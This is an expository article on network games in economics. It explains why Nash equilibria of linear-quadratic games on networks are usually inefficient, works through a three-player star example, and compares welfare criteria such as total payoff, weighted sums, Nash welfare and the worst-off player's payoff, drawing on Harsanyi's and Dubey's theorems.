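# Why Nash equilibria of network games are usually inefficient, and how total payoff is used to judge them

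## Writing down the game and finding its equilibrium

A network game is a mathematical model of people, firms or countries whose choices affect the others they are linked to. Economists use these games to study pupils who work harder when their friends do, firms that do research with partners, and offenders who learn from one another. Each player chooses for their own benefit. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a list of everyone's actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A planner who could set everyone's action would usually reach a higher total payoff, because each player ignores how their choice affects their neighbours. To find out how much higher, we first have to write down the game and find its equilibrium.

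*Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) gives the standard definition. The players are the nodes of a fixed graph, described by an adjacency matrix G. The entry g_ij is 1 if player i has a link to player j and 0 if not, or some other number if links differ in strength. No player has a link to themselves. Player i picks an action x_i, often an amount of effort or money, and receives a payoff u_i that depends on x_i and on the actions of i's neighbours. If a more distant player changes their action while i and i's neighbours keep theirs, u_i stays the same. Distant players still matter because they influence players who influence i, and much of the theory is about tracking these chains.

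A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff when everyone else's actions are held fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response to the others' actions.

The smallest network, two players joined by one link, is enough to show the problem. The textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2002) describes two friends on a joint project who can each work hard or goof off. The first number in each cell is the first friend's payoff.

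| | Second works hard | Second goofs off |
|---|---|---|
| **First works hard** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First goofs off** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second friend works hard, the first gets 2 from working and 3 from goofing off. If the second goofs off, the first gets 0 from working and 1 from goofing off. Goofing off is the best response either way, and the second friend faces the same payoffs, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to goof off and get 1 each. Both would prefer that they both work and get 2 each. But a friend who starts working while the other goofs off drops from 1 to 0, and a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing alone.

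This is the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Arms races, price wars and overgrazed commons can have the same structure, but don't always. Osborne notes that the matrix above is the wrong model if each friend would rather work when the other works.

Even in this game, the equilibrium may not predict what everyone does. Osborne treats a Nash equilibrium as a steady state among people who have played often, against changing opponents, and know what to expect. In an experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross that comes close to those conditions, 78% of subjects made the selfish choice in the last 10 of 20 rounds. Some of the others may have been inexperienced, or may have cared about the other person's money as well as their own, in which case they were playing a different game from the one in the table. Osborne therefore calls the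 evidence inconclusive. The definition also does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that there is only one, so existence and uniqueness have to be established for each game.

### Effects on payoffs and effects on incentives

The two friends' problem is an externality, the effect of one player's action on the payoffs of others. An externality is positive when a player's higher action raises a neighbour's payoff and negative when it lowers that payoff. Separately, a higher action can change the neighbour's incentives. Actions are strategic complements if a player wants to raise their own action when a neighbour raises theirs, and strategic substitutes if the player wants to lower it.

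People often confuse externalities with strategic complementarity. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguish them. An externality, which they call a "spillover", is the effect of one player's action on another's payoff, while complementarity concerns the effect on the other's best action. The sign of the externality from j to i is the sign of ∂u_i/∂x_j. Whether the actions are complements or substitutes depends on the sign of ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j, which is the change in i's marginal payoff from their own action when j does more.

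Either sign of one can go with either sign of the other:

- **Positive externality, complements.** Compatible software is worth more to me when my colleagues use it, and their using it gives me more reason to adopt it.
- **Positive externality, substitutes.** My neighbour's vaccination protects me, and for that very reason I have less to gain from getting my own.
- **Negative externality, substitutes.** When a competitor puts more of a similar product on the market, my firm's profit falls and its best reply is to produce less.
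- **Negative externality, complements.** A neighbour's showy new car makes mine look worse and tempts me to spend more on the next one.

*Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) treats the two distinctions separately throughout, and its examples include software and vaccination. *Coordination Failures* (Bowles and Chen, 2025) builds a taxonomy of coordination problems by crossing the two distinctions, and counts conspicuous consumption as a "public bad".

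The prisoner's dilemma above shows why the separation matters. If we treat the payoffs as amounts, working hard lowers a friend's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. The externality is therefore large and positive, but the incentive to work doesn't depend on the other's choice, so the actions are neither strict complements nor strict substitutes. The equilibrium is still worse for both friends than if both worked hard.

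### The linear-quadratic game

Two actions per player are too few to show how the shape of a network matters. The standard model lets each player choose any amount x_i ≥ 0 and gives them the payoff

u_i = b_i x_i − ½x_i² + φ x_i Σ_j g_ij x_j.

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, introduced a somewhat richer version of the game, which also allows for competition between all players. The first term of the payoff is the standalone return, b_i per unit of effort, which a player earns even without links. The second is a cost that rises increasingly fast with effort. The third is the player's effort times the total effort of their neighbours, scaled by φ. A player without links would choose x_i = b_i.

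To find the best response, hold the neighbours' actions fixed and differentiate u_i with respect to x_i. This gives b_i − x_i + φ Σ_j g_ij x_j. The payoff curves downward in x_i, so it peaks where the derivative is zero:

x_i = b_i + φ Σ_j g_ij x_j.

Each player starts from their standalone level and adds φ times whatever their neighbours do in total. The rule is a straight line, which is why the model is so easy to work with. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, show that local public goods, competition between firms and peer effects among students all lead to best responses of this form, once the model allows for limits on what players can choose. (Symbols vary between authors. Bramoullé and Kranton write δ with the opposite sign to φ, and Jackson and Zenou write α for b.)

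In this payoff, the parameter φ controls both of the distinctions above. Extra effort by a neighbour j changes u_i at the rate φ g_ij x_i and changes i's incentive at the rate φ g_ij. From here on φ is positive, so the game has both complements and positive externalities. Network games in general need not combine the two. Bramoullé and Kranton allow an extra term in u_i that depends only on what the others do. Player i cannot influence this term, so it drops out of the derivative and leaves every best response unchanged, but it can make the externality larger, smaller or negative. Two games can therefore have the same equilibrium actions and differ completely in how good those actions are for the group.

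An equilibrium has to satisfy all n best-response equations at once. Stacking the actions into a vector x and the standalone returns into a vector b turns them into x = b + φGx. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − φG)x = b, where I is the identity matrix, and so

x = (I − φG)^(-1) b.

This is the unique Nash equilibrium provided that φ times the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, explains the condition as requiring that the encouragement players give one another not outpace the rising cost of effort. The largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the network as a whole passes effects along.

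### A three-player star

Take three players in a star: a centre with links to two leaves, and no link between the leaves. Let b = 1 for everyone and φ = 0.25. The two leaves are in the same position, so two equations are enough:

x_centre = 1 + 0.25 × 2 x_leaf

x_leaf = 1 + 0.25 x_centre

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x_centre = 1.5 + 0.125 x_centre, so the centre chooses 1.5/0.875 = 1.714 and each leaf chooses 1.429. All three choose more than the 1 they would choose alone, and the centre chooses the most, although the players differ only in their position.

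Players can reach the same numbers without using matrices, by adjusting their actions repeatedly. Suppose each starts at the standalone level of 1 and then, in each round, plays a best response to what the others did in the previous round.

| Round | Centre | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 1.688 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 1.703 | 1.422 |
| Limit | 1.714 | 1.429 |

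Each round adds the effects that have travelled one link further. The equilibrium is the infinite sum b + φGb + φ²G²b + …, and the entries of G^k count the walks of length k from one player to another. A walk is a route along the links that can revisit players. From the centre there is one walk of length zero (staying put), two of length one, two of length two (out to either leaf and back), four of length three and four of length four. Multiplying by 0.25 for each step gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.016, or 1.703, the centre's value in round 4.

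Sociologists had used this discounted count of walks for decades to measure how well placed someone is in a network. It is called Katz–Bonacich centrality, after Leo Katz, who proposed an early version in 1953, and Phillip Bonacich, who developed it in 1987. Ballester and colleagues proved that when b = 1 for everyone, as in the star, each player's equilibrium action equals their centrality. When standalone returns differ, each walk is weighted by the b of the player at its far end. In the teaching note *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, Golub (2018) interprets each walk as a chain of best responses. If one leaf's standalone return rises by 1, its action rises by 1.071, the centre's by 0.286, and the other leaf's by 0.071, even though the two leaves aren't linked.

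Counting walks also explains the eigenvalue condition. In the star, the number of walks doubles every two steps, so it grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.414, per step, which is the largest eigenvalue of the star's matrix. Each step also multiplies a walk's weight by φ. With φ = 0.25, the product of these two factors is 0.354, so long walks add little and the sum converges. The limit for this network is φ = 0.707. Just below it, at φ = 0.7, the equilibrium formula gives 120 for the centre and 85 for each leaf. At φ = 0.8 the formula gives negative numbers, which are not permitted actions, and no equilibrium exists because every increase in effort leads to a larger one. The model therefore has an equilibrium only when network effects are moderate, and results that rely on the formula are subject to the same restriction.

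In equilibrium, x_i equals b_i + φ Σ_j g_ij x_j, so the benefit terms in u_i add up to x_i². Subtracting the cost of ½x_i² leaves a payoff of ½x_i². Jackson and Zenou use this result to link payoffs to centrality, since more central players choose higher actions and therefore earn more. In the star, the centre earns 1.469 and each leaf earns 1.020, compared with 0.5 for a player with no links.

Total payoff, V, is the sum of all the players' payoffs, so a unit of payoff counts the same whoever receives it. At the star's equilibrium, V is 3.510. The social optimum is the list of actions a planner would choose to make V as large as possible. In the star, all three players exert more effort at the social optimum than at equilibrium.

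## Choosing the welfare criterion: what adding up payoffs assumes

A planner maximising total payoff must include the effect of each player's effort on the neighbours' payoffs. Extra effort by player i raises the neighbours' combined payoff at the rate φ Σ_j g_ij x_j. Adding this to the effect on i's own payoff and setting the sum to zero gives x_i = b_i + 2φ Σ_j g_ij x_j, which is the best-response rule with the link strength doubled. In the star, this gives an effort of 4 for the centre and 3 for each leaf. Total payoff rises from 3.510 at equilibrium to 5, of which the centre gets 2 and each leaf gets 1.5, and all three players are better off.

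When everyone gains from a change, few people would deny that it is an improvement. But many other actions would have made all three players better off, and the planner chose 4, 3 and 3 only because they give the largest sum of payoffs. Preferring the sum to other ways of combining payoffs requires assumptions about what payoffs measure.

### What the sum adds to Pareto efficiency

A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it exists. To check this, we compare each player's payoff only with that player's own payoffs in other outcomes. Ng notes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can analyse Pareto efficiency without comparing one person's utility with another's, but that questions about distribution need such comparisons.

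An outcome with the largest possible sum of payoffs is Pareto efficient, because any change that helped one player and hurt nobody would raise the sum.

A Pareto efficient outcome doesn't always have the highest total payoff. In the two friends' project, suppose the first friend works and gets 0, while the second goofs off and gets 3. This outcome is Pareto efficient because the second friend would get less than 3 in any other outcome. But its total is 3, and the total when both work is 4. Ajorlou points out in *Introduction to Network Models* that in a prisoner's dilemma every outcome except the equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Pareto efficiency is therefore enough to fault the equilibrium, but it doesn't help us choose among the other three outcomes.

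A planner could also give the players different weights and maximise Σ_i θ_i u_i. If the second friend's payoff counts more than twice as much as the first's, the outcome with payoffs 0 and 3 has the highest weighted total. Golub gives the general result that if every payoff function is strictly concave, every Pareto-efficient outcome maximises a weighted sum for some non-negative weights. (A payoff function is strictly concave if the average of any two different lists of actions gives a higher payoff than the average of the two lists' payoffs.) Under that condition, choosing among efficient outcomes amounts to choosing weights, and the plain sum gives everyone the same weight.

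Without concavity, some efficient outcomes do not maximise any weighted sum of payoffs. Suppose that working together gave each friend a payoff of only 1.4 instead of 2. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome where both work is still Pareto efficient. But one of the two lopsided outcomes has a higher weighted total, whatever the weights. With equal weights, each lopsided outcome totals 3 and working together totals 2.8, so a planner who maximises the sum would have one friend do all the work for nothing.

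The linear-quadratic payoff isn't concave in everyone's actions together either, because it contains the product x_i x_j. In the star, any actions that maximise a sum of payoffs with positive weights are still Pareto efficient, but Golub's result doesn't guarantee that every efficient outcome maximises such a sum.

### Doubling one player's payoff

Doubling leaf A's payoff, with the payoffs of the centre and leaf B unchanged, doesn't alter A's preferences, so A's best response and the Nash equilibrium stay the same. The planner's problem changes because A's payoff now counts twice in the sum. The table shows what happens when A's payoff counts once, twice or three times, with all payoffs in their original units.

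| | Actions (centre, A, B) | Payoffs (centre, A, B) | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium, any weight** | 1.714, 1.429, 1.429 | 1.469, 1.020, 1.020 | 3.510 |
| **Optimum, A counts once** | 4, 3, 3 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 5 |
| **Optimum, A counts twice** | 4.8, 2.8, 3.4 | 0.72, 2.24, 1.70 | 4.66 |
| **Optimum, A counts three times** | 6, 3, 4 | −1.5, 3, 2 | 3.5 |

When A's payoff counts twice, the centre works harder because its effort benefits A. A works a little less, because its own costs also count double while the benefit it gives the centre counts only once. B works more because the centre's extra effort makes B's effort more productive. The centre's payoff is now 0.72, about half of what it had at equilibrium. If A's payoff counts more than about 9.9 times as much as the others', the weighted sum has no maximum, since the planner can always raise it by demanding more effort.

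We can't determine which of these optima is right from the players' behaviour. If we use a payoff function only to predict a player's choices, doubling it describes that player's preferences equally well. To add payoffs up, we also need to be able to compare the sizes of different players' gains. We don't need a common zero point, since adding a constant to a player's payoff adds the same constant to the total at every outcome.

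Researchers can change the units of payoff without meaning to. In Golub's version of the game, each player has a cost coefficient γ_i, so that effort costs ½γ_i x_i². Dividing player i's payoff by γ_i simplifies the algebra and leaves every best response unchanged, but Golub warns that it changes how player i's welfare enters the total. Suppose leaf A starts with a standalone return of 2 per unit of effort, a cost of x_A² and a link strength of 0.5. Dividing A's payoff by 2 turns A into an ordinary leaf of the star. A planner maximising the sum of the original payoffs would choose 4.8 for the centre, 2.8 for A and 3.4 for the other leaf. With the simplified payoffs, the planner would choose 4, 3 and 3. Golub calls the assumption of equal cost coefficients even more troubling than that of symmetric links, and lists relaxing both as an open problem.

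### Payoffs that can change hands

If payoffs are in money, and each player values an extra euro the same however many they already have, money is the common unit. Economists call this transferable utility. Using the sum then makes practical sense, because the players can divide a larger total so that everyone gains.

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, write down the payments. Suppose a change raises the total from V_old to V_new. Give each player their old payoff plus a share η_i of the increase, where the shares add up to 1. Player i's transfer is then

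η_i (V_new − V_old) + (i's old payoff − i's new payoff).

The transfers add up to zero, so they require no outside money. At the actions 4.8, 2.8 and 3.4 from the table, the total payoff is 1.150 higher than at equilibrium, but the centre's payoff is lower. If the players share the gain equally, the leaves together pay the centre 1.133. The centre then ends up with 1.853 and each leaf with 1.404, all above their equilibrium payoffs.

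The players could do better still with the actions 4, 3 and 3, which give them 1.490 to share. A larger total lets them give everyone more, however they want to divide it. So with transferable utility the efficient actions are the ones that maximise the unweighted sum, and the players can use transfers to settle who gets what. Transfers also make sense of the odd result in the modified prisoner's dilemma. If one friend does all the work and the other transfers 1.5 to them, both end up with 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 they would each get by working together. They would need a binding agreement, though, because the friend who goofs off would rather keep the full 3.

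Often nobody makes such payments. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests that require only that the payments be possible. In Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. With transferable utility, a change passes this Kaldor–Hicks test exactly when it raises total payoff.

The standard objection is that compensation doesn't help the losers if they never receive it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trains learning programs on a game called Escape Room, which shows how large the problem can be. With five players, a door opens if at least three pull a lever at the same time. Each player who pulls loses 1, and each player waiting at the open door gets 10. Selfish learners end up with about 0 each because pulling only helps other players. The largest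 total is 17, with two players getting 10 and three losing 1. Going from 0 to 17 easily passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, yet it leaves three of the five players worse off. The players could take turns at the lever, but in the groups that learned to escape, the same ones usually pulled it every time.

In the linear-quadratic game, too, maximising the sum of payoffs can make some players worse off. Yan and colleagues prove that, when links are weak, this happens to players who have many neighbours but few neighbours of neighbours, such as the player at the centre of a large star.

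Another weakness of money as a common unit is that an extra euro may do much more for a poor player than for a rich one, but a sum of money payoffs counts both euros equally. We could give the poor player a larger weight, but then we are comparing how much people benefit, which we used money to avoid. Many economists reject such comparisons. Ng defends them, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice.

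### When unequal weights leave nothing to share

Giving one player a larger weight can also backfire. Yan and colleagues study a regulator who chooses a weight for each player and uses taxes and subsidies to steer the equilibrium. The taxes must pay for the subsidies, and no player may end up worse off than at the original equilibrium. Transfers don't change the unweighted total payoff, so the regulator can meet both conditions only with actions that keep this total at or above its original equilibrium level. With three or more players, the regulator can achieve the highest weighted sum among all such actions.

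If the weights are nearly equal, the unweighted total rises and the regulator can give everyone a share of the increase. If the weights are very unequal, the regulator goes as far as the conditions allow, and the total ends up back at its equilibrium level. With no increase to share, every player gets only their equilibrium payoff, including the one with the large weight. Yan and colleagues call this the "agent priority paradox".

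In our star, this takes little inequality. When leaf A counts three times as much as the others, the planner's preferred actions give an unweighted total of 3.5, slightly less than the equilibrium's 3.510. The regulator has to stop at 3.510, so a threefold weight on one leaf is enough to eliminate everyone's gain.

Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of three firms that do research together, with linear-quadratic payoffs. The range of weights that allows everyone to gain narrowed as the links became stronger. As expected, it hardly depended on the standalone return. If every player has the same return, doubling it doubles all actions and quadruples all payoffs, so the comparison between totals doesn't change.

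The paradox arises because the regulator applies the weights to payoffs before transfers. A regulator who can transfer money and wants to favour leaf A would do better to maximise the unweighted total and give A a larger share of the increase. If the regulator can't transfer money, weighting the payoffs may be the only way to favour A, but then the regulator can't compensate the centre.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

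Many payoffs, such as a pupil's good grade or a vaccinated person's immunity, can't be transferred to someone else. The best-known argument for adding up such payoffs is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Earlier philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had argued for utilitarianism, but they took the summing for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

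Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises:

- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for a given person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Some utility function therefore exists whose probability-weighted average reproduces the ranking. Its name is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.
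- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

These premises imply that we can represent the overall ranking as a sum of the individual utilities, if we scale each person's utility suitably.

If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, they are equally good for everyone and so equally good overall. Overall value therefore depends only on the individual expected utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two lotteries to run. Each person's expected utility is then the average of what the two lotteries would give them, and overall value is the average of the two overall values. The same holds for any other mixing probability, with weighted averages. A function that preserves weighted averages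 has to be linear, so overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the third premise lets us take all the weights to be positive.

The difficulty for network games is choosing the weights. Preferences over lotteries don't fix the scale of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so doubling leaf A's payoff doesn't affect the theorem, just as it didn't affect the equilibrium. The theorem supports maximising some weighted sum of payoffs, but it doesn't establish that the weights should be equal in the units the modeller happened to use. To justify equal weights, we need a way to compare the players' units and a principle of impartiality.

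Harsanyi offered a separate argument for impartiality. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group. If this observer follows expected utility theory, they rank outcomes by the average of the members' utilities, which for a fixed group gives the same ranking as the sum. The argument still requires the utilities to be on a common scale.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that, even if we accept Harsanyi's theorem, it adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which he never showed to measure well-being. Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and each person ranked lotteries by the expected square root of their own well-being. An outcome where two people have 9 and 0 has more total well-being than one where they have 4 each, 9 against 8. But the square roots add up to 3 in the first and 4 in the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours the equal outcome.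 On this view, he defended adding up these utilities, but not adding up well-being as utilitarians had in mind.

Greaves replies that the objection assumes a precise scale of well-being existed before anyone brought in lotteries. She thinks it probably didn't, because people could say that one life went better than another, but words such as "well-being" and "happiness" didn't settle how many times larger one improvement was than another. Harsanyi could then reasonably use choices under risk to make the scale precise, and Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". If she is right, Harsanyi's sum is as close to the utilitarians' sum as anyone could ask, but in the example, maximising it would still mean choosing 4 and 4 over 9 and 0. So how much inequality a planner accepts when maximising a sum depends on the scale used to measure payoffs.

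Other critics reject the premises. In Peter Diamond's example, a planner has a single prize that would benefit two people equally. The sum of utilities is the same whether the planner gives the prize to one of them or tosses a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. If they are right, the overall ranking shouldn't obey expected utility theory. Greaves also reports objections to the third premise. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer a lottery that gives everyone slightly worse prospects but is sure to leave them equal. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that a planner should defer to people's tastes but not to their mistaken beliefs about which outcomes are likely.

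### The worst-off player and the product of payoffs

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to a game, this means maximising the smallest payoff. One can also maximise the product of the payoffs, often called Nash welfare after John Nash's work on bargaining. For a given total, the product is largest when everyone gets the same payoff, and it falls to zero if anyone gets nothing.

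Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, use a formula that covers both the sum and the product:

Σ_i w_i g_i(u_i),

where w_i is a positive weight and g_i is an increasing function. With equal weights and g_i(u) = u, this is the total payoff. With g_i(u) = log u it is the logarithm of the product, so maximising it maximises the product. The logarithm rises steeply at low payoffs and flattens out at high ones, which is why a gain to a player who has little counts for more.

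In the star, the choice between these criteria makes little difference:

| | Actions (centre, each leaf) | Payoffs (centre, each leaf) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 1.71, 1.43 | 1.47, 1.02 | 3.51 |
| **Largest sum** | 4, 3 | 2, 1.5 | 5 |
| **Largest product** | 4.10, 2.96 | 1.76, 1.61 | 4.99 |
| **Best worst-off player** | 4.15, 2.95 | 1.66, 1.66 | 4.98 |

Total payoff is 0.02 below its maximum when all three payoffs are made equal, and 1.49 below it at the equilibrium. In this example, a planner would judge the equilibrium nearly the same way under any of the three criteria.

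The criteria differ more in what they require us to know. Doubling leaf A's payoff doubles the product at every outcome, so the actions with the largest product stay the same, and the product therefore suits players whose payoffs have no common unit. It needs a meaningful zero, because adding a fixed amount to one player's payoff can change which actions have the largest product, and it only works if payoffs are positive. In bargaining, the natural zero is what each player would get without an agreement. Mohamed and colleagues had to add 5 to every payoff in Escape Room before computing Nash welfare, since players who pull the lever have negative payoffs.

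Judging an outcome by its worst-off player requires comparing how well off the players are on a common scale with a common zero. This criterion suits cases where the payoff is something nobody can do without, such as clean water or basic safety. It is also extreme, because a tiny gain for the worst-off player outweighs any loss to the others that still leaves them better off than that player. A weighted sum suits a planner who can defend particular weights, for example because some players are poorer. The plain sum is easiest to defend if the players can make transfers to each other, or if they swap roles often enough for gains and losses to even out.

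When roles are fixed and transfers are impossible, the sum and the product can favour very different outcomes. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five learning programs on a game called Clean Up. Each apple a program eats is worth 1. Apples stop growing if waste fills a river, and a program that cleans the river earns nothing for it. In one method, each program's objective combined its own rewards with the rewards of the others. In another, the programs disliked being ahead of or behind the others, and estimated the others' rewards from their own experience. (The results below count only apples, and leave out any value that a program's objective places on the others' apples.)

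| | Total apples | Nash welfare | Apples for the poorest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own and others' rewards combined** | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| **Dislike of inequality, estimated rewards** | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Nash welfare here is essentially the geometric mean, so it equals the average number of apples when everyone has the same. For the inequality-averse programs, it was very close to their average of 271. The difference in totals may be due to chance, since the 95% intervals over eight training runs are ±316 and ±93, but the difference in Nash welfare is far too large for chance to explain. A third method, which rewarded programs for the others' gains, had a higher total of 1,530 but a Nash welfare of only 70. The two poorest programs in those groups did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing.

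In Commons Harvest, where seven programs have to leave enough apples for the trees to regrow, total payoff and Nash welfare rank the methods in opposite orders. Purely selfish programs gathered 211 apples with a Nash welfare of 30. Programs rewarded for the others' gains gathered 657, but their Nash welfare was below 6 because nearly all the extra apples went to one program. The larger harvest could leave all seven better off if that program could hand apples to the others, but the game doesn't allow this.

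## Testing whether an equilibrium is efficient

In the star, we found the planner's optimum by solving a second set of equations and compared it with the equilibrium. This often isn't practical, because payoffs are complicated or we know them only near the players' current actions. We can still test an equilibrium by checking how a small change in one player's action would affect everyone's payoff.

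### The test for total payoff

Suppose payoffs are smooth and the equilibrium is interior, meaning that every player could do slightly more or slightly less. Each player j is then at the top of their own payoff curve, where the slope is zero:

∂u_j/∂x_j = 0.

If total payoff is at its maximum, its slope with respect to x_j must be zero too:

∂V/∂x_j = ∂u_j/∂x_j + Σ_{i≠j} ∂u_i/∂x_j = 0.

At the equilibrium the first term is zero, which leaves only the combined marginal effect of j's action on everyone else's payoffs. So an interior equilibrium can maximise total payoff only if, for every player, these effects on the others add up to zero.

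If they don't, a small change in one action raises the total. Suppose the centre of the star works 0.1 more than at equilibrium. Its own payoff falls by only 0.005, because its payoff curve is nearly flat at the top. Each leaf gains 0.036, so the total rises by 0.066. A small increase in one action also raises the total in any linear-quadratic game with positive φ where some player has an active neighbour, so the equilibrium of such a game never maximises total payoff.

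An equilibrium that fails this test is not a social optimum. If V is concave, any equilibrium that passes is a social optimum. Otherwise it might not be, because the slopes of V are also zero at lower peaks and saddle points.

### The test for Pareto improvements

The change above cost the centre 0.005. To find out whether a small change could make everyone better off, we collect the marginal effects in a matrix D with entries D_ij = ∂u_i/∂x_j. For the star's equilibrium, D is:

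| | Centre's action | A's action | B's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centre's payoff** | 0 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| **A's payoff** | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |
| **B's payoff** | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |

The test for total payoff adds up each column of D. For the Pareto test, suppose the players change their actions by small amounts d_1, …, d_n, which form a vector d. Their payoffs change by approximately Dd, so everyone gains if every entry of Dd is positive.

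The mathematician Paul Gordan proved in 1873 that for any matrix D, exactly one of the following is true:

- There is a d for which every entry of Dd is positive.
- There are weights θ, none negative and not all zero, for which θᵀD = 0.

Both can't be true. If θᵀD = 0, the weighted sum of the payoff changes, θᵀDd, is zero for every d, but it would be positive if everyone gained. One of them must be true because the payoff changes Dd that the players can bring about form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface through zero. If this surface misses the region where everyone gains, a flat boundary separates the two, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary gives the weights.

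These are the Pareto weights from the previous section. If they exist, no small change benefits everyone to first order. If payoffs are also concave and all the weights are positive, the equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

In the star, no such weights exist. D has no negative entries, so the weighted column sums can all be zero only if every player with a positive entry in their row has zero weight. All three players have a positive entry, so all three weights would have to be zero. Some small change therefore helps everyone. For example, if all three players work 0.1 more, the centre gains 0.086 and each leaf gains 0.033. The same reasoning applies to any interior equilibrium with positive externalities where each player benefits from at least one other player's action.

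An equilibrium can fail the test for total payoff and still be Pareto efficient. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and harms a fishery downstream, while nothing the fishery does affects the factory. The factory loses from any change in its output, so no change helps both, and putting all the weight on the factory satisfies θᵀD = 0. But a slight cut in output would barely lower the factory's payoff and would raise the total. If the fishery could pay the factory to make the cut, both could gain.

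### How typical inefficiency is

When each player chooses one number, an interior equilibrium must satisfy n equations in n unknown actions. The weights θ exist only if the rows of D are also linearly dependent, which adds another equation. A system with more equations than unknowns usually has no solution.

Dubey (1986), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, turned this idea into a theorem. It covers games with at least two players, twice continuously differentiable payoffs, and strategy sets that are simplices, such as intervals, triangles and tetrahedra. For an open and dense set of these games, there are finitely many equilibria, and in every Pareto-efficient equilibrium at least one player is at a vertex of their strategy set. The vertices of an interval are its endpoints, so if players choose amounts between a minimum and a maximum, an equilibrium where nobody chooses either one is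 typically inefficient.

"Dense" means that we can move any game into the set by changing its payoffs as little as we like. "Open" means that a game in the set stays there if we change its payoffs slightly.

In an example from Dubey's 1983 working paper of the same title, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each has a favourite pair of numbers. A player's payoff is minus the squared distance from the chosen pair to their favourite. Suppose player 1's favourite is (0.2, 0.8) and player 2's is (0.6, 0.4). Each sets their own number to the value they prefer, so the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.4) and both get −0.16. At (0.4, 0.6), halfway between their favourites, both would get −0.08.

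The Pareto-efficient outcomes in this game are the points on the line between the two players' favourites. The equilibrium lies on that line only if the players agree about at least one of the two numbers, and it maximises total payoff only if they agree about both.

Dubey's theorem allows small changes to payoffs that let any player affect any other. A fixed network can rule out some of these changes, and an efficient equilibrium can then survive those that remain. Suppose a café is the centre of a star with two neighbours, who aren't linked to each other. One enjoys the café's music and the other hates it. One gains only if the music gets louder and the other only if it gets quieter, so no small change in the players' actions helps both. If their payoffs are strictly concave, the equilibrium is Pareto efficient, and it remains so after any small change to the payoffs that adds no new links.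 Dubey extends the theorem only to narrower classes of games in which small changes to payoffs can still move the marginal effects in every direction.

A fixed network makes no such difference for total payoff. If players i and j have a link, we can add a small term c x_j to i's payoff. Like the extra term that Bramoullé and Kranton allow, it leaves the equilibrium unchanged. But it raises the sum of the effects of j's action on the others by c, so if that sum was zero, it no longer is. In any network with at least one link, an interior equilibrium that maximises total payoff therefore does so by coincidence.

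In games with finitely many actions, players may randomise, and a vertex is a pure strategy, which puts all the probability on one action. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, state Dubey's result for this case. They say that in a generic game, an equilibrium can be Pareto efficient only if at least one player uses a pure strategy. Both friends use pure strategies in the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so this result can't be used to show that the equilibrium is inefficient.

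### Equilibria that pass the tests

The simplest efficient equilibria are those without externalities. If φ = 0, each player's best action is also best for the group. The externalities only need to be zero at the equilibrium itself, as they are in Dubey's example when the players agree about both numbers. Effects on different neighbours can also cancel, for instance if a little more music from the café benefits one neighbour exactly as much as it bothers the other.

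In a zero-sum game, payoffs add up to zero at every outcome. Any gain to one player is a loss to the others, and equal weights satisfy θᵀD = 0 everywhere. But few conflicts are exactly zero-sum. If two firms advertise to compete for a fixed number of customers, both could gain by cutting back together, because advertising costs money.

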